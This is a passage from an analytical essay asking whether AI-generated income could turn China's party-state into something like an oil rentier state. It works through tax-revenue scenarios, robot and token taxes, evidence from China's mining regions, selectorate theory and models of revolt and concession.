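| VAT and consumption tax | 8.3 | 3.3 | −5.0 |
| Land sales | 4.2 | 1.7 | −2.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 4.1 | 16.7 | +12.6 |
| Profits from state firms | 0.9 | 3.5 | +2.6 |
| Other | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |
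| Total (rounded) | 37.3 | 38.6 | +1.3 |

Government revenue would rise slightly, because extra tax on profits would more than cover the losses. But as a share of output, revenue would fall from 27% to 14%. The government would need another 36 trillion yuan a year to return to 27%. Corporate income tax could raise this if it took 21% of all non-wage income, compared with just under 7% today. Alternatively, if the state owned half the capital that earned this income, it could take 29% of its half of the income as dividends.

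The Party might not need that much, since it could keep paying for everything it does now and let private owners have the rest. But its finances are already weak. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports an IMF estimate that China's public sector ran a deficit of 14.3% of GDP in 2025, including local governments' financing companies and special funds. Replacing all the lost wages would cost 47 trillion yuan a year, more than all the government's revenue in the example.

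The assumption about spending is the one I would trust least if this were a forecast rather than an illustration.

 

Household consumption was 39% of China's GDP in 2023, against 59% in the average OECD country, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank. In the example it would fall to about 8% of output. Nearly everything the machines made would have to go to other uses, such as new data centers, weapons or exports, or companies would not earn the profits. China already leans this way. In *我国公共部门资源规模与用途估测*, Lu (2026) estimates that public-sector resources equaled 48% of GDP in 2023 on a broad count, and that more than half of them went into technology, industry and production capacity. If benefits or dividends kept household spending at today's level instead, VAT and consumption tax would bring in 5 trillion yuan more than the table shows.

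The corporate tax figure may also be too high. China taxes approved high-technology companies at 15% instead of the usual 25%, and firms that keep buying chips can deduct a lot of depreciation.

Revenue would also shift from the provinces to Beijing. Local governments collect the land revenue and run nearly all social insurance funds, while the central government takes about 64% of corporate income tax. Central transfers already make up 45% of local revenue in the general budget. A provincial leader whose budget came mostly from Beijing would have less reason to care whether local people had work.

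### Ways to get hold of the money

**State ownership.** ChinaTalk reports that firms with some state ownership produce 30–40% of China's GDP, yet profits from state firms make up only 2% of government revenue. This is partly because the government collects only a set share of those profits, though it can raise that share quickly. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved an increase partway through the budget year, and payments from firms under the central government rose by 73%.

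State investment funds can buy stakes in companies that the state didn't found. A national semiconductor fund began its third round in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI followed in 2025. If the companies succeeded, the state would share in their profits without passing a new tax. But these sums are far smaller than the trillions in the example, and the investments can lose money.

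Special shares give the state influence over a company out of proportion to its stake. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 1% stake pays almost nothing in dividends. Party committees inside private firms don't bring in money either, though they can tell the Party what a firm is doing and put pressure on its managers. Their influence varies widely between firms.

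Controlling companies can still let the Party direct a lot of money. When it campaigned for "common prosperity" in 2021, Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to causes it favored. If the Party could tell AI companies what to build, whom to serve and where to donate, it could use much more income than appeared in its budget. How well this worked would depend partly on whether private owners became the Party's rivals or supporters.

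Licensing gives the Party another way to control these companies. Since 2023, firms that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators could limit the number of permits, or sell them, much as other governments sell radio frequencies.

The option most like collecting oil revenue may be to charge for the electricity and computing that AI runs on. Two state companies carry nearly all of China's electricity, and state telecom firms own much of the network and many data centers. The government could take a large part of AI income through the prices these companies charge, even if every AI developer were private.

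Local residents would have little chance to delay data center construction. ChinaTalk points out that the state owns urban land and that village heads often make deals over rural land without real consent. In Guizhou, a poor province with many data centers, temporary workers build them and outsiders get the technical jobs. Residents told a visiting student that the centers had "pretty much no impact" on them.

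### Robot taxes and token taxes

China's payroll contributions make workers more expensive relative to machines. Employers typically pay an extra 16% of wages for pensions, 6% for medical insurance and 5–12% for a housing fund. A firm that replaces someone earning 10,000 yuan a month saves another 2,700 to 3,400 yuan a month in contributions. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk that these costs discourage hiring and push employers toward outsourcing, interns and AI.

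A robot tax would reduce this advantage by charging firms for automation. Chinese researchers were discussing the idea by 2019. In August 2025 Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, revived it by suggesting that a company could send robots to farm wasteland and give the state a share of what they produced. This would work like an oil royalty, which a government collects on output even when the producer makes no profit. Cai Lei, a former vice president of the online retailer JD.com, objected that such a tax would take resources from leading companies when China needs to compete for technological leadership.

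The objection is likely to matter to leaders who put so much money into industry. It would matter less if China were well ahead, or if the state took its share by owning the companies. A robot tax also might not help the workers whom robots replaced, especially since Xi Jinping opposes welfare. In April 2025, however, two researchers at state think tanks warned that AI could cause structural unemployment and widen income gaps, and recommended better social security and fairer income distribution.

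The government could instead try taxing the remaining workers more. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to taxation. With ε set to 1 for illustration, a fall in labor's share from 56.1% to 11.2% would cut the maximum from 36% of GDP to 10%. China now raises 7.7% of GDP from contributions and personal income tax. To keep raising that much after such a fall, it would have to take about two thirds of all wages.

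Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax instead. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and AI companies often charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of the price, added at the point of sale, and would apply only to final consumption to avoid discouraging investment. The cloud company that runs the model would first check the number of tokens from outside the system. If that failed, it would use a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system's internal workings.

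A token tax would benefit countries that import AI because they could tax it where people use it, even if the model runs abroad. China would gain less because it has its own AI companies to tax, and foreign governments would collect the token tax on those companies' foreign customers. Because the tax exempts sales between businesses, it would miss much of the AI that replaced workers in factories and offices. It would also be hard to collect when users run a model on their own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved. Several leading Chinese developers release models that anyone can run this way.

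Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax could weaken that incentive, because a government that relied on it for revenue would depend on machines being used, whoever used them. Their account of rentier states is too simple on this point, since they wrongly describe most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty.

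### How far AI is like oil

Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, and oil from a good field can sell for many times what it costs to produce. AI loses its value faster. A model loses customers when a rival releases a better one, and data centers need new chips every few years. This is a serious objection to the intelligence curse, because an AI industry with these costs could have enormous sales and very little rent.

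In the worked example, if 60% of the 249 trillion yuan of non-wage income had to go back into chips, power stations and new models, about 100 trillion would be left. The government would have to take more than half of that in corporate tax to keep its revenue at 27% of output.

Competition would also push prices down, and the gains would go to customers and to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as electricity, land or chips. The Party controls the grid and the supply of land, so it could do well even if Chinese AI companies barely made a profit. It can also limit competition at home by deciding which models people may use. It has no such power over foreign markets, where Chinese companies would have to match their rivals' prices.

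China's AI industry also needs advanced chips and chipmaking machines, some of which are imported and subject to export controls. And it needs skilled researchers and engineers, who can emigrate or do their jobs badly. Oil states have similar needs, but they could hire foreign companies to do the difficult work and still keep most of the profit. China can't easily buy the best foreign work in AI, because it is competing with the countries that produce it.

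Some of these limits would weaken if AI systems did the research and robots did the building. Dependence on skilled staff would weaken the most. Dependence on foreign chips would probably weaken more slowly, because a chip factory needs many specialized machines and very pure materials, which would take time to reproduce even with unlimited engineering talent. Investment would still use power and materials but no longer provide many jobs. Competition might get fiercer, since other countries could automate their research too.

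Oil gives a ruler both spare money and less need for workers, but AI might not provide both. If the Party were in a close race with foreign rivals, it could have to reinvest nearly all its AI income even while it had little use for most of its people. It could not afford much of the patronage that Ross describes in oil states, and it would have no economic reason to spend what money it did have on schools or clinics, so ordinary people could be worse off than in an oil state.

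### Mining areas and oilfields inside China

Parts of China already depend on industries that make a lot of money with relatively few workers. Comparing these places with the rest of China avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, because the whole country has the same ruling party and national laws.

In *China's Contained Resource Curse* (2022), the political scientist Jing Vivian Zhan used statistics and fieldwork to study how minerals affect local government and development. Zhan explains in an essay for the news site Sixth Tone that the book examines capital, labor and the state separately to determine whom resources harm. It finds that mining favors capital over labor, and that mining areas have more than their share of corruption and social conflict. According to CUHK, the Hong Kong university where Zhan did this work, officials who grant mining permits demand kickbacks. AI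 licenses and electricity quotas could offer officials the same opportunity.

Zhan, Duan and Zeng report the finding closest to the rentier argument. They compared Chinese regions over time and did field research in selected mining areas. Local governments that depended more on natural resources spent less on education and health care, partly because the local economy needed less labor. It was also because governments left some of their duties to mining companies, and because both officials and residents thought too much about the short term. So governments under Party rule have invested less in people when their economies needed fewer of them, as the intelligence curse predicts.

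Zhan's more hopeful finding, that the Chinese state has managed to contain the curse, is harder to apply to AI income. *Coping with the Resource Curse*, a chapter of the book, analyzes how the state limits the damage at local levels, and Zhan stresses that it can redistribute some of the gains. But the authorities above a mining county can move money around or remove a corrupt official. If AI income went mainly to Beijing, the government that collected it would have no authority above it. Young people in mining regions can also leave for jobs elsewhere, because the country still needs workers.

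Evidence from Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most Uyghurs live, suggests that oil and gas production can reduce violence. In *Oilfields, Mosques and Violence* (2018), the political scientists Ji Yeon Hong and Wenhui Yang compared production with violent incidents in the region's 86 counties. Counties that produced more had less violence. Companies might have avoided dangerous places, so Hong and Yang also looked at underground reserves, which don't depend on how violent a county is. They concluded that companies' choice of location did not explain the pattern. The effect was weaker in counties with many mosques.

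Hong and Yang found no evidence that extraction was associated with stronger public security or drastic changes in the population's ethnic makeup. It was associated with better local economic conditions, particularly more employment and higher incomes for employees of state firms. If those gains explain the calm, AI wealth, which would create few jobs, would not have the same effect unless the government found another way to distribute the money.

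The study measures violence by people in Xinjiang, not repression by the state. It went online in February 2018, too early to cover most of the mass detention of Uyghurs that began in 2017. The oil jobs and any calm they brought did not prevent the detentions.

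## Selectorate theory and whose support the leader needs

Oil money makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers, but every ruler still depends on particular people, such as generals, ministers and police chiefs. Selectorate theory is an attempt to predict how a ruler will treat the whole population, based on how many of these people there are and how easily the ruler could replace them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The concept comes from political scientist Susan Shirk's 1993 study of China, as Hanson and Gallagher (2012) note in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*.

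### Few supporters or many

The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal or practical part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, consists of the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Where voters elect a president directly, S is nearly all adults and W is about half of S. In a British-style parliamentary system, half the voters in half the districts are enough, so W is about a quarter of S. Juntas and monarchies have a small S and a small W. One-party states also tend to have a small W, but they can draw its members from a very large S.

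A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money, contracts and posts, or with public goods, such as clean air and safe streets, which everyone enjoys. Suppose the leader has 200 to spend and can either split it equally among the coalition or buy a public good worth 1 to every person in the country. If the coalition has 50 members, each would get 4 in cash, so cash is the better way to keep their support. If it has 400 members, each would get only 0.5 in cash and would prefer the public good. The public good becomes the better choice once the coalition exceeds 200 members. People outside the coalition get nothing when the leader pays cash and 1 each when the leader buys the public good, even though the leader cares no more about them.

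The ratio of W to S determines how much of the 200 the leader has to spend at all. A challenger could offer all of it to a coalition of 50, or 4 each, for the first year. After that, the new leader would rebuild the coalition out of people he liked and trusted, and someone who had helped him into office would have only a W/S chance of a place in it. The incumbent has already done this sorting, so current supporters can expect to be paid for as long as the leader lasts. If supporters value money in proportion to its amount and there are no public goods, the smallest yearly payment that keeps each of them loyal is:

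payment = 4 × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d × W/S)

Here d is what a payment next year is worth compared with the same payment now. With d at 0.9 and a coalition of 50, the results are:

| Size of S | W/S | Payment to each supporter | Total cost | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4.00 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 36 | 164 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 21 | 179 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | 20 | 180 |

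A leader can keep easily replaced supporters loyal with a tenth of what a rival could offer them. Most of this effect comes from the first few potential replacements, and enlarging the selectorate from a thousand people to a million adds almost nothing.

### Revolts, and revenue that needs little labor

In the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate could do nothing to a leader except work less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, gave them the option of revolt. Their leader has to satisfy the coalition and also keep the public from joining a revolutionary who promises to share power with half the population. The leader's budget is:

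R + N × r × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

The right side is spending, made up of g units of public goods at a price of p each and private goods worth z for each member of the coalition. The left side is revenue. N is the number of people, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each person produces, which rises with public goods because healthy, informed and mobile people get more done. R is what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call free resources, meaning revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. AI income that does not depend on labor would belong in R.

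Some public goods, mainly free assembly, a free press and open communication, also help people organize against the government. The literature calls these coordination goods. In the model, a revolt is more likely to succeed when there are more public goods, and people rebel if they expect to gain more than they lose by doing so.

A leader who faces a credible threat of revolt can therefore expand public goods, which makes people more content, or contract them, which leaves people angrier but less able to act. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example of 10,000 people, nobody rebels if public goods are below 233 units, where a revolt would succeed about 35% of the time, or above 465, where it would succeed 96% of the time but people would have little to gain. Leaders with a coalition of 39 to 662 people would provide an amount between these two levels if they ignored the public, and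 so would risk revolt. Those with up to 494 supporters do best by contracting public goods, and those with more do best by expanding them.

Contraction, the suppression of coordination goods such as a free press, reduces government revenue because people who cannot communicate or travel freely produce less. The loss is smaller when less of that revenue comes from labor. Suppose contraction costs a government 30% of its labor-based revenue, and its total revenue is 1,000. If 900 of that comes from labor, contraction costs 270. If only 100 does, it costs 30. A ruler willing to pay 100 to eliminate the risk of revolt would tolerate a free press in the first case and shut it down in the second.

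In 2025, China's government raised about 23 trillion yuan from payroll contributions, personal income tax, taxes on spending, and land sales. If suppression cost it the same 30% of this money, it would lose 7 trillion yuan, or 19% of its total revenue. In the earlier example, in which output doubled and labor's share fell by four fifths, these sources brought in about 9 trillion, so the loss would be less than 3 trillion, or 7% of total revenue.

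Contraction also makes it easier for a leader to shrink the coalition. Supporters normally resist purges because each might be next. But when private rewards make up more of what supporters get, those who survive a purge gain more from it and have less reason to resist. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example of a successful purge is Saddam Hussein's in July 1979. Days after becoming president of Iraq, he read out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a ruling party meeting. Guards took them away one at a time, and those he had not named cheered.

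### What the data show

To test the model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith separated cases in which unrest had risen over the previous five years from cases in which it had fallen. They measured unrest by counting demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions. They then predicted how democratic a country's institutions would be five years later and how it would score on an index of coordination goods. The index combined civil liberties, radios per person, general strikes (as a sign of free assembly) and whether the government reported its tax revenue. The data on coordination goods cover 108 countries from 1972 to 1994, and the data on institutions cover 134 countries from 1962 to 1999.

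Where unrest was rising and the coalition was as small as the scale allows, extra oil exports or aid worth 10% of GDP went with a fall in coordination goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In countries with large coalitions, oil and aid had no clear effect on coordination goods. Extra oil exports worth 10% of GDP also went with a slightly smaller coalition. The difference was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to one country in twelve dropping by one of the scale's four steps. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that governments with this kind of revenue respond to revolutionary threats by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, whereas governments without it provide more public goods and democratize.

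The model predicts that free resources matter only when there is a threat. The oil estimates do not support this part very well:

| Outcome five years later | Measure of institutions | Oil estimate, unrest rising | Oil estimate, unrest falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination goods | Coalition size | −0.010 | −0.014 |
| Coordination goods | Polity democracy index | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Institutions | Coalition size | −0.016 | −0.011 (not significant) |
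| Institutions | Polity democracy index | −0.035 | −0.030 |

These estimates are for the smallest coalitions, and the two outcomes are on different scales, so the useful comparison is across each row. Oil reduced coordination goods at least as much when unrest was falling as when it was rising. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge that the oil estimate remains strong when unrest is falling. They rely instead on a joint test of oil and aid, which was not significant in one of the two versions, and on how much more of the variation the model explains when unrest is rising.

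A country that had twenty riots five years ago and has fifteen now counts as facing a declining threat, though its ruler may still have much to fear. Both the measure of unrest and the index of coordination goods also include general strikes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, although the results were similar with civil liberties alone. The data therefore suggest that oil harms freedom in small-coalition countries, but they cannot show whether it would do so under a ruler with nothing to fear.

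A companion paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, found that for leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cut the risk of losing office by around half. The same amount of oil cut it by about 20%, but this result disappeared once the analysis included aid. After five years in office, these leaders' risk was less than a sixth of what it had been in the first month, while the risk for leaders with large coalitions had hardly changed. Major earthquakes, which no leader can prevent, led to more protest in small-coalition countries, and a freer press increased it slightly more. So autocrats who restrict the press to prevent protest seem to be right that a freer press encourages it.

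All of this depends on measuring W, and the standard index is crude. It adds up the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the regime is civilian and whether parties compete, so it can take only five values. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, point out that the index correlates at 0.8 with democracy and ask whether W explains anything that democracy does not. The 2003 book tried to control for democracy, but it used only the part of democracy that W and S could not predict. Clarke and Stone prove that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

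When they put democracy back into the models, 33 of the book's 70 estimates for coalition size lost statistical significance or changed sign. The estimate for government spending went from +2.3 to −4.5. The book credited the largest coalitions with 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times too many.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but not its conclusion. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* controlled for the elements of democracy that are not in W and found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. This is good evidence against the claim that W predicts nothing, but it helps less with China, because most of the variation in W is between democracies and autocracies, and the question about the Party concerns only the autocratic end of the scale. The index also gives a point for civilian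 rule, so China is not at the very bottom, where the estimated effect of oil is largest.

### If nobody could revolt

AI could increase or reduce the threat of revolt. Free resources make revolt more tempting in a small-coalition country, because ordinary people get little of the money now and would get much more under a government that needed the support of half of them. But surveillance and automated coercion could make a revolt so unlikely to succeed that nobody would try. The leader would then need to satisfy only the coalition.

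In that case, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that more free resources would make no difference to coordination goods. But besides raising R, AI would reduce what the government earns from its people's work, which is one of its reasons to provide public goods. The following figures are not in their 2008 paper, but were calculated with its equations and settings to show the combined effect of both changes. They are for a coalition of 100 in a population of 10,000. In the second and third rows, labor brings in a fifth as much revenue as before at any given level of public goods.

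| Economy | Public goods if people could revolt | Public goods if they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Labor-based, with free resources of 1,000 | 233 | 286 |
| AI-based, with free resources of 100,000 | 107 | 107 |
| AI-based, with free resources of 400,000 | 137 | 327 |

For comparison, total revenue in the labor-based economy is about 77,000 if people could revolt and 86,000 if they could not.

In the first row, a leader who no longer fears revolt relaxes a little. The model supports this gentler prediction as long as the economy runs on labor. In the second row, the government is somewhat richer than before, but public goods fall by more than half whether or not people could revolt. They fall because the leader has much less to gain from having productive citizens, not because the leader is trying to stop anyone from organizing.

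The third row, where revenue is about five times the original, shows both predictions. A leader who still fears revolt provides 137 units of public goods, because the prize for overthrowing the government has become so large. A leader who is safe from revolt provides 327, more than in the labor-based economy. Members of the coalition enjoy public goods too, and once they are very rich, they value another unit of clean air or medical research more than another payment.

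The exact numbers depend on arbitrary settings, but they show that more wealth and less threat need not change the result in the same direction, and that the amount of wealth matters. The numbers also depend on treating roads, clinics and newspapers as a single good. A rich and safe elite would probably want the clinics but might not want the newspapers.

### Danger from the public and danger from the elite

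A leader who had nothing to fear from the public could still lose power to a rival at the top. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tested whether leaders respond differently to these two dangers. The theory predicts that leaders who fear a mass uprising will enlarge their coalition, because they need to win over more people, and that leaders who fear a coup will carry out purges and shrink it.

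They first estimated the risk of revolution and of a coup in about 7,400 country-years, using the leader's health and time in office, recent protest, economic growth and existing institutions. They then used these risks to predict how coalition size would change over three years, from the year before the risk to two years after it. They measured coalition size with a new index that runs from 0 to 1 and can take thousands of values. A 10-point rise in the estimated chance of revolution was associated with a coalition 0.014 larger, and the same rise in the estimated chance of a coup with one 0.039 smaller.

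Fear of a revolution mattered more than an actual revolution, which had no effect on average. That fits the idea that leaders act before the danger arrives. But the statistical models explained less than 10% of the changes in risk within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that this is to be expected, because a leader will already have dealt with any threat that outsiders can see coming. That may be true, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the models explain so little because the theory is correct or because it predicts poorly.

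If the result holds, it counts against the gentler prediction. Fear of the public has been one reason autocrats share power. An AI-funded Party that no longer feared its citizens would lose that reason. It would still face danger from generals and senior officials, and the predicted response is a purge. The Party might arrest fewer protesters and more officials, and the system would become harder to reverse.

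But the effect of coup risk was concentrated in countries with medium-sized coalitions. It was close to zero in countries with the smallest coalitions, perhaps because there are few people left to purge. China would be near the small end of the new index, which measures how independent election authorities and opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether one party, the military or a family controls the succession. The link between fear of revolution and a larger coalition did appear in small-coalition countries. The evidence that China would lose a reason to open up is therefore stronger than the evidence that purges would increase.

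The 2022 paper also treats a leader's failing health as a danger in itself. Supporters stay loyal because they expect years of rewards, so they start looking for their next patron when they think the leader is dying. Xi Jinping turned 73 in 2026. AI could make the Party richer and its police more effective, but unless it also extended Xi's life, his supporters would still have to think about his successor.

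### Who chooses the leader in China

China has no rule that says how many people's support a general secretary needs. These are the usual candidates, with the sizes of the four top bodies when the Party filled them in 2022:

| Group | Members | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | 7 | Makes the biggest decisions | A strong general secretary largely picks it |
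| Central Military Commission | 7 | Commands the forces that could remove a leader | Xi chairs it and can dismiss officers |
| Politburo | 24 | Includes the heads of the main Party bodies and largest cities | Meets only about once a month |
| Central Committee | 205, plus alternates | Formally elects the Politburo and general secretary | Senior leaders choose the candidates |
| Party members | About 100 million | Every leader comes from among them | Ordinary members have no say in the choice |

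Shirk thought of the Central Committee as the selectorate. Its members include provincial leaders and ministers, who owe their posts to the leaders above them but also vote on those leaders. Shirk called this "reciprocal accountability", though Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, say it is still unclear how it works. They also report the objection that Shirk neglected retired elders and the army. Both mattered a great deal in 1989, when Deng Xiaoping had the army crush the protests around Tiananmen Square and removed the general secretary, even though he did not hold that post himself.

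Most plausibly, the winning coalition (W) is between a handful of people and a couple of hundred, and the selectorate (S) is either the Central Committee or some wider group of senior officials and officers. The loyalty prediction barely depends on the choice of S. Under the earlier formula, with a coalition of 24 and a selectorate of 205, the leader must give each supporter about 11% of what a challenger could offer in the first year. If the selectorate is instead the whole Party, the figure is 10%.

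Lack of money does not limit a leader with a coalition this small. Paying every full member of the Central Committee a billion yuan a year would cost 205 billion yuan, or about half a percent of the government's 2025 revenue. The Party could already afford that, so AI income would add little to its power to buy the elite. It would instead change how much the Party loses by neglecting everyone else.

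China is also the hardest case for the theory to explain. Gallagher and Hanson argue that if small coalitions provide few public goods, as the theory holds, every Communist country should look like North Korea. China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores for the size of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) in nearly all the years the 2003 data cover. Yet China and Vietnam began to grow quickly, built schools and roads, and reduced poverty without any change in the size of the coalition. South Korea and Taiwan had made similar gains under dictatorships.

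Gallagher and Hanson trace the failure to two assumptions. One is that all public goods rise and fall together, so that a leader cannot build schools and jail organizers at the same time. China has done both. Its state firms laid off more than 30 million workers between 1997 and 2001, and when the workers protested, the authorities often paid the back wages and pensions they were owed, expanded welfare programs, and arrested the protest leaders. They found only a handful of protests that joined workers from different workplaces, and none that crossed regional boundaries.

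The other assumption is that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so only numbers matter. Gallagher and Hanson think who is in the coalition matters more. Deng changed the coalition's interests without enlarging it by bringing in provincial officials who had gained from market reforms and supported further reform.

There is a fairly good reply to the first criticism. In an article that discussed China, Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argued that successful autocracies restrict coordination goods, such as political rights and a free press, while supplying other public goods, such as roads and schools. Gallagher and Hanson accept that this fits China, but they note that the article never mentions the selectorate or the winning coalition. AI wealth would weaken the case for supplying either kind of good. Schools would lose much of their economic return. A free flow of information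 would lose its economic return too, and it would still be dangerous for as long as people could use it to organize.

The second criticism has no good answer within the theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2015) adds that S and W may not mean much where no formal institutions govern how power changes hands, and calls the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. The newer index of coalition size doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how open a country's politics is. It would not change if the number of people Xi really depended on fell from 24 to 5.

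### Would AI owners and operators join the coalition?

A person belongs to the winning coalition only if the leader cannot stay in power without that person's support, so owning something valuable is not enough. When private business grew, the Party admitted entrepreneurs as members, which gave them status and contacts but no power to remove a general secretary. The owner of a large AI company would be in a similar position as long as the Party could withdraw the company's license, cut off its electricity or put someone else in charge. But if the company would fail without its founder, or if the founder could move the best models and staff abroad, the Party would have to bargain.

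The people who run the systems have a stronger claim. If the army, the police and the power grid all relied on models that a few hundred engineers could switch off or alter, the leader would need those engineers much as earlier rulers needed palace guards. The theory suggests that the leader would make them replaceable. The Party could train more engineers than it needs, have rival teams run separate systems, and give no team control of everything. In the first table, going from no spare candidates to one for every supporter cut the cost of loyalty from 200 to 36. AI that could maintain other AI would provide the spare candidates without the Party having to train people, though the leader would then have to trust the AI.

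Provincial leaders are the most likely to lose influence. They gained it after 1978 because Beijing needed them to deliver growth in their provinces. If most income came from data centers and automated factories whose profits and taxes went to Beijing, a provincial Party secretary would have much less to offer. Provincial leaders could keep their seats on the Central Committee while the national leader paid less attention to how they voted.

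So the coalition would probably gain some technical and security officials, lose some regional and economic ones, and could well shrink. This alone would have little effect on the public's share of spending, because a leader who depends on 24 people already has almost no reason to win their loyalty with public goods, and would have only slightly less reason with 12. A smaller coalition would matter more because fewer people would be in a position to force a change of course, making one less likely. In 1976, a month after Mao's death, a few senior leaders and the head of the leadership's guard unit arrested the radicals around his widow, which cleared the way for Deng's return and the reforms.

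Who the leader's supporters were would also matter. Deng's allies wanted growth, which at the time required giving farmers, traders and local governments more freedom. A coalition of security chiefs and data center managers could want growth just as much without having that reason to loosen control.

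## What citizens can withhold from the Party

Almost all of China's 1.4 billion people are outside the small group whose support keeps the general secretary in office, but they can still make trouble for the Party by refusing to work, ignoring its rules or protesting. As a last resort, they could join an attempt to overthrow it. AI would weaken some of this leverage more than the rest.

A strike pressures an employer by stopping production, so it would lose most of its force if machines could maintain nearly all output. Chinese strikers also have little legal protection because the constitution has not guaranteed a right to strike since 1982.

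Refusing to cooperate is safer than striking. People can do the minimum at work, ignore an official campaign, or have no children when the government wants more of them. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* counts "lying flat" (dropping out of the competition for money and status) as a form of discontent, alongside public protest. AI could do the work of employees who stop trying, but the government would still need citizens to have children.

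People do not need jobs to protest or revolt. Unemployed people can block a road as well as workers can, so citizens would keep this leverage after automation unless the Party also got better at preventing or breaking up crowds.

### When a ruler has to make concessions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain how the threat of revolt can give people influence without elections in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In the simplest version of their model, a rich elite rules, and the citizens could take over the economy by revolution. The elite's share of national income is θ, and a revolution would destroy a share μ. Citizens get 1 − θ if they accept the present system and 1 − μ if they overthrow it, so revolution pays when:

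1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

If the elite takes half of national income, citizens gain from a revolution as long as it destroys less than half of the economy. If labor's share fell to 5% and the elite kept the rest, citizens would gain even from a revolution that destroyed 90% of the economy. On this measure alone, AI wealth would make the Party less safe.

An elite threatened with revolt can give citizens some of its income, repress them, or give them power by letting them vote. It chooses the option by which it loses least. Citizens therefore gain income or power only if the threat of revolt is credible and the elite would lose more by repressing them than by making a concession.

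This version assumes that every revolution succeeds, so it leaves out the thing AI might change most. A simple extension includes the chance of failure. Citizens will accept any benefit at least as large as what they could expect to gain by revolting:

smallest acceptable offer = chance of success × prize − cost of revolt

The prize is what citizens would gain if they won. The cost is what they would lose by trying, such as their wages, liberty or lives. The numbers below are made up to show how the rule works.

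| Situation | Chance of success | Prize | Cost of revolt | Smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI wealth | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| AI wealth, revolt almost hopeless | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| AI wealth, revolt difficult | 0.05 | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| AI wealth, chance unchanged | 0.2 | 500 | 5 | 95 |

In the second row, the country is much richer, but the regime does not have to offer citizens anything. This result depends on their chance of success falling faster than the prize rises. If the prize were 500 and their chance of success were 2%, citizens could still demand the original 5. With a 5% chance, they could demand 20, four times as much.

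The regime will pay only if repression would cost it more. If repression costs 8, the regime pays the 5 in the first row but represses citizens in the last two, where they want 20 and 95. Cheaper repression can therefore hurt citizens in two ways, by making revolt less likely to succeed and by making it cheaper to repress any demand that remains.

The rule also treats citizens as if they made one decision together. But one more protester barely changes the chance of success and still risks prison, so people may stay home even when a revolt would benefit nearly everyone. Once they see a crowd, many may change their minds at the same time, which makes the chance of success hard for both the rulers and the public to estimate.

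### Promises that last only as long as the threat

Citizens can threaten revolt when a war, a recession or a scandal brings them together, but they cannot sustain that threat for decades. A ruler may promise pensions or higher wages during the crisis and withdraw them afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites sometimes give people the vote, which gives citizens power they can still use after the threat of revolt has faded.

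Suppose citizens will agree not to revolt in exchange for benefits worth a total of 20 to them today. They value a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now, and they know the ruler will pay only in years when they could revolt. If they can revolt this year, and the chance of being able to in any later year is q, then a payment of x in each year when they could revolt is worth x × (1 + 9q) to them today.

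| Chance of being able to revolt in any later year | Payment needed each time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 10.5 |
| 0% | 20.0 |

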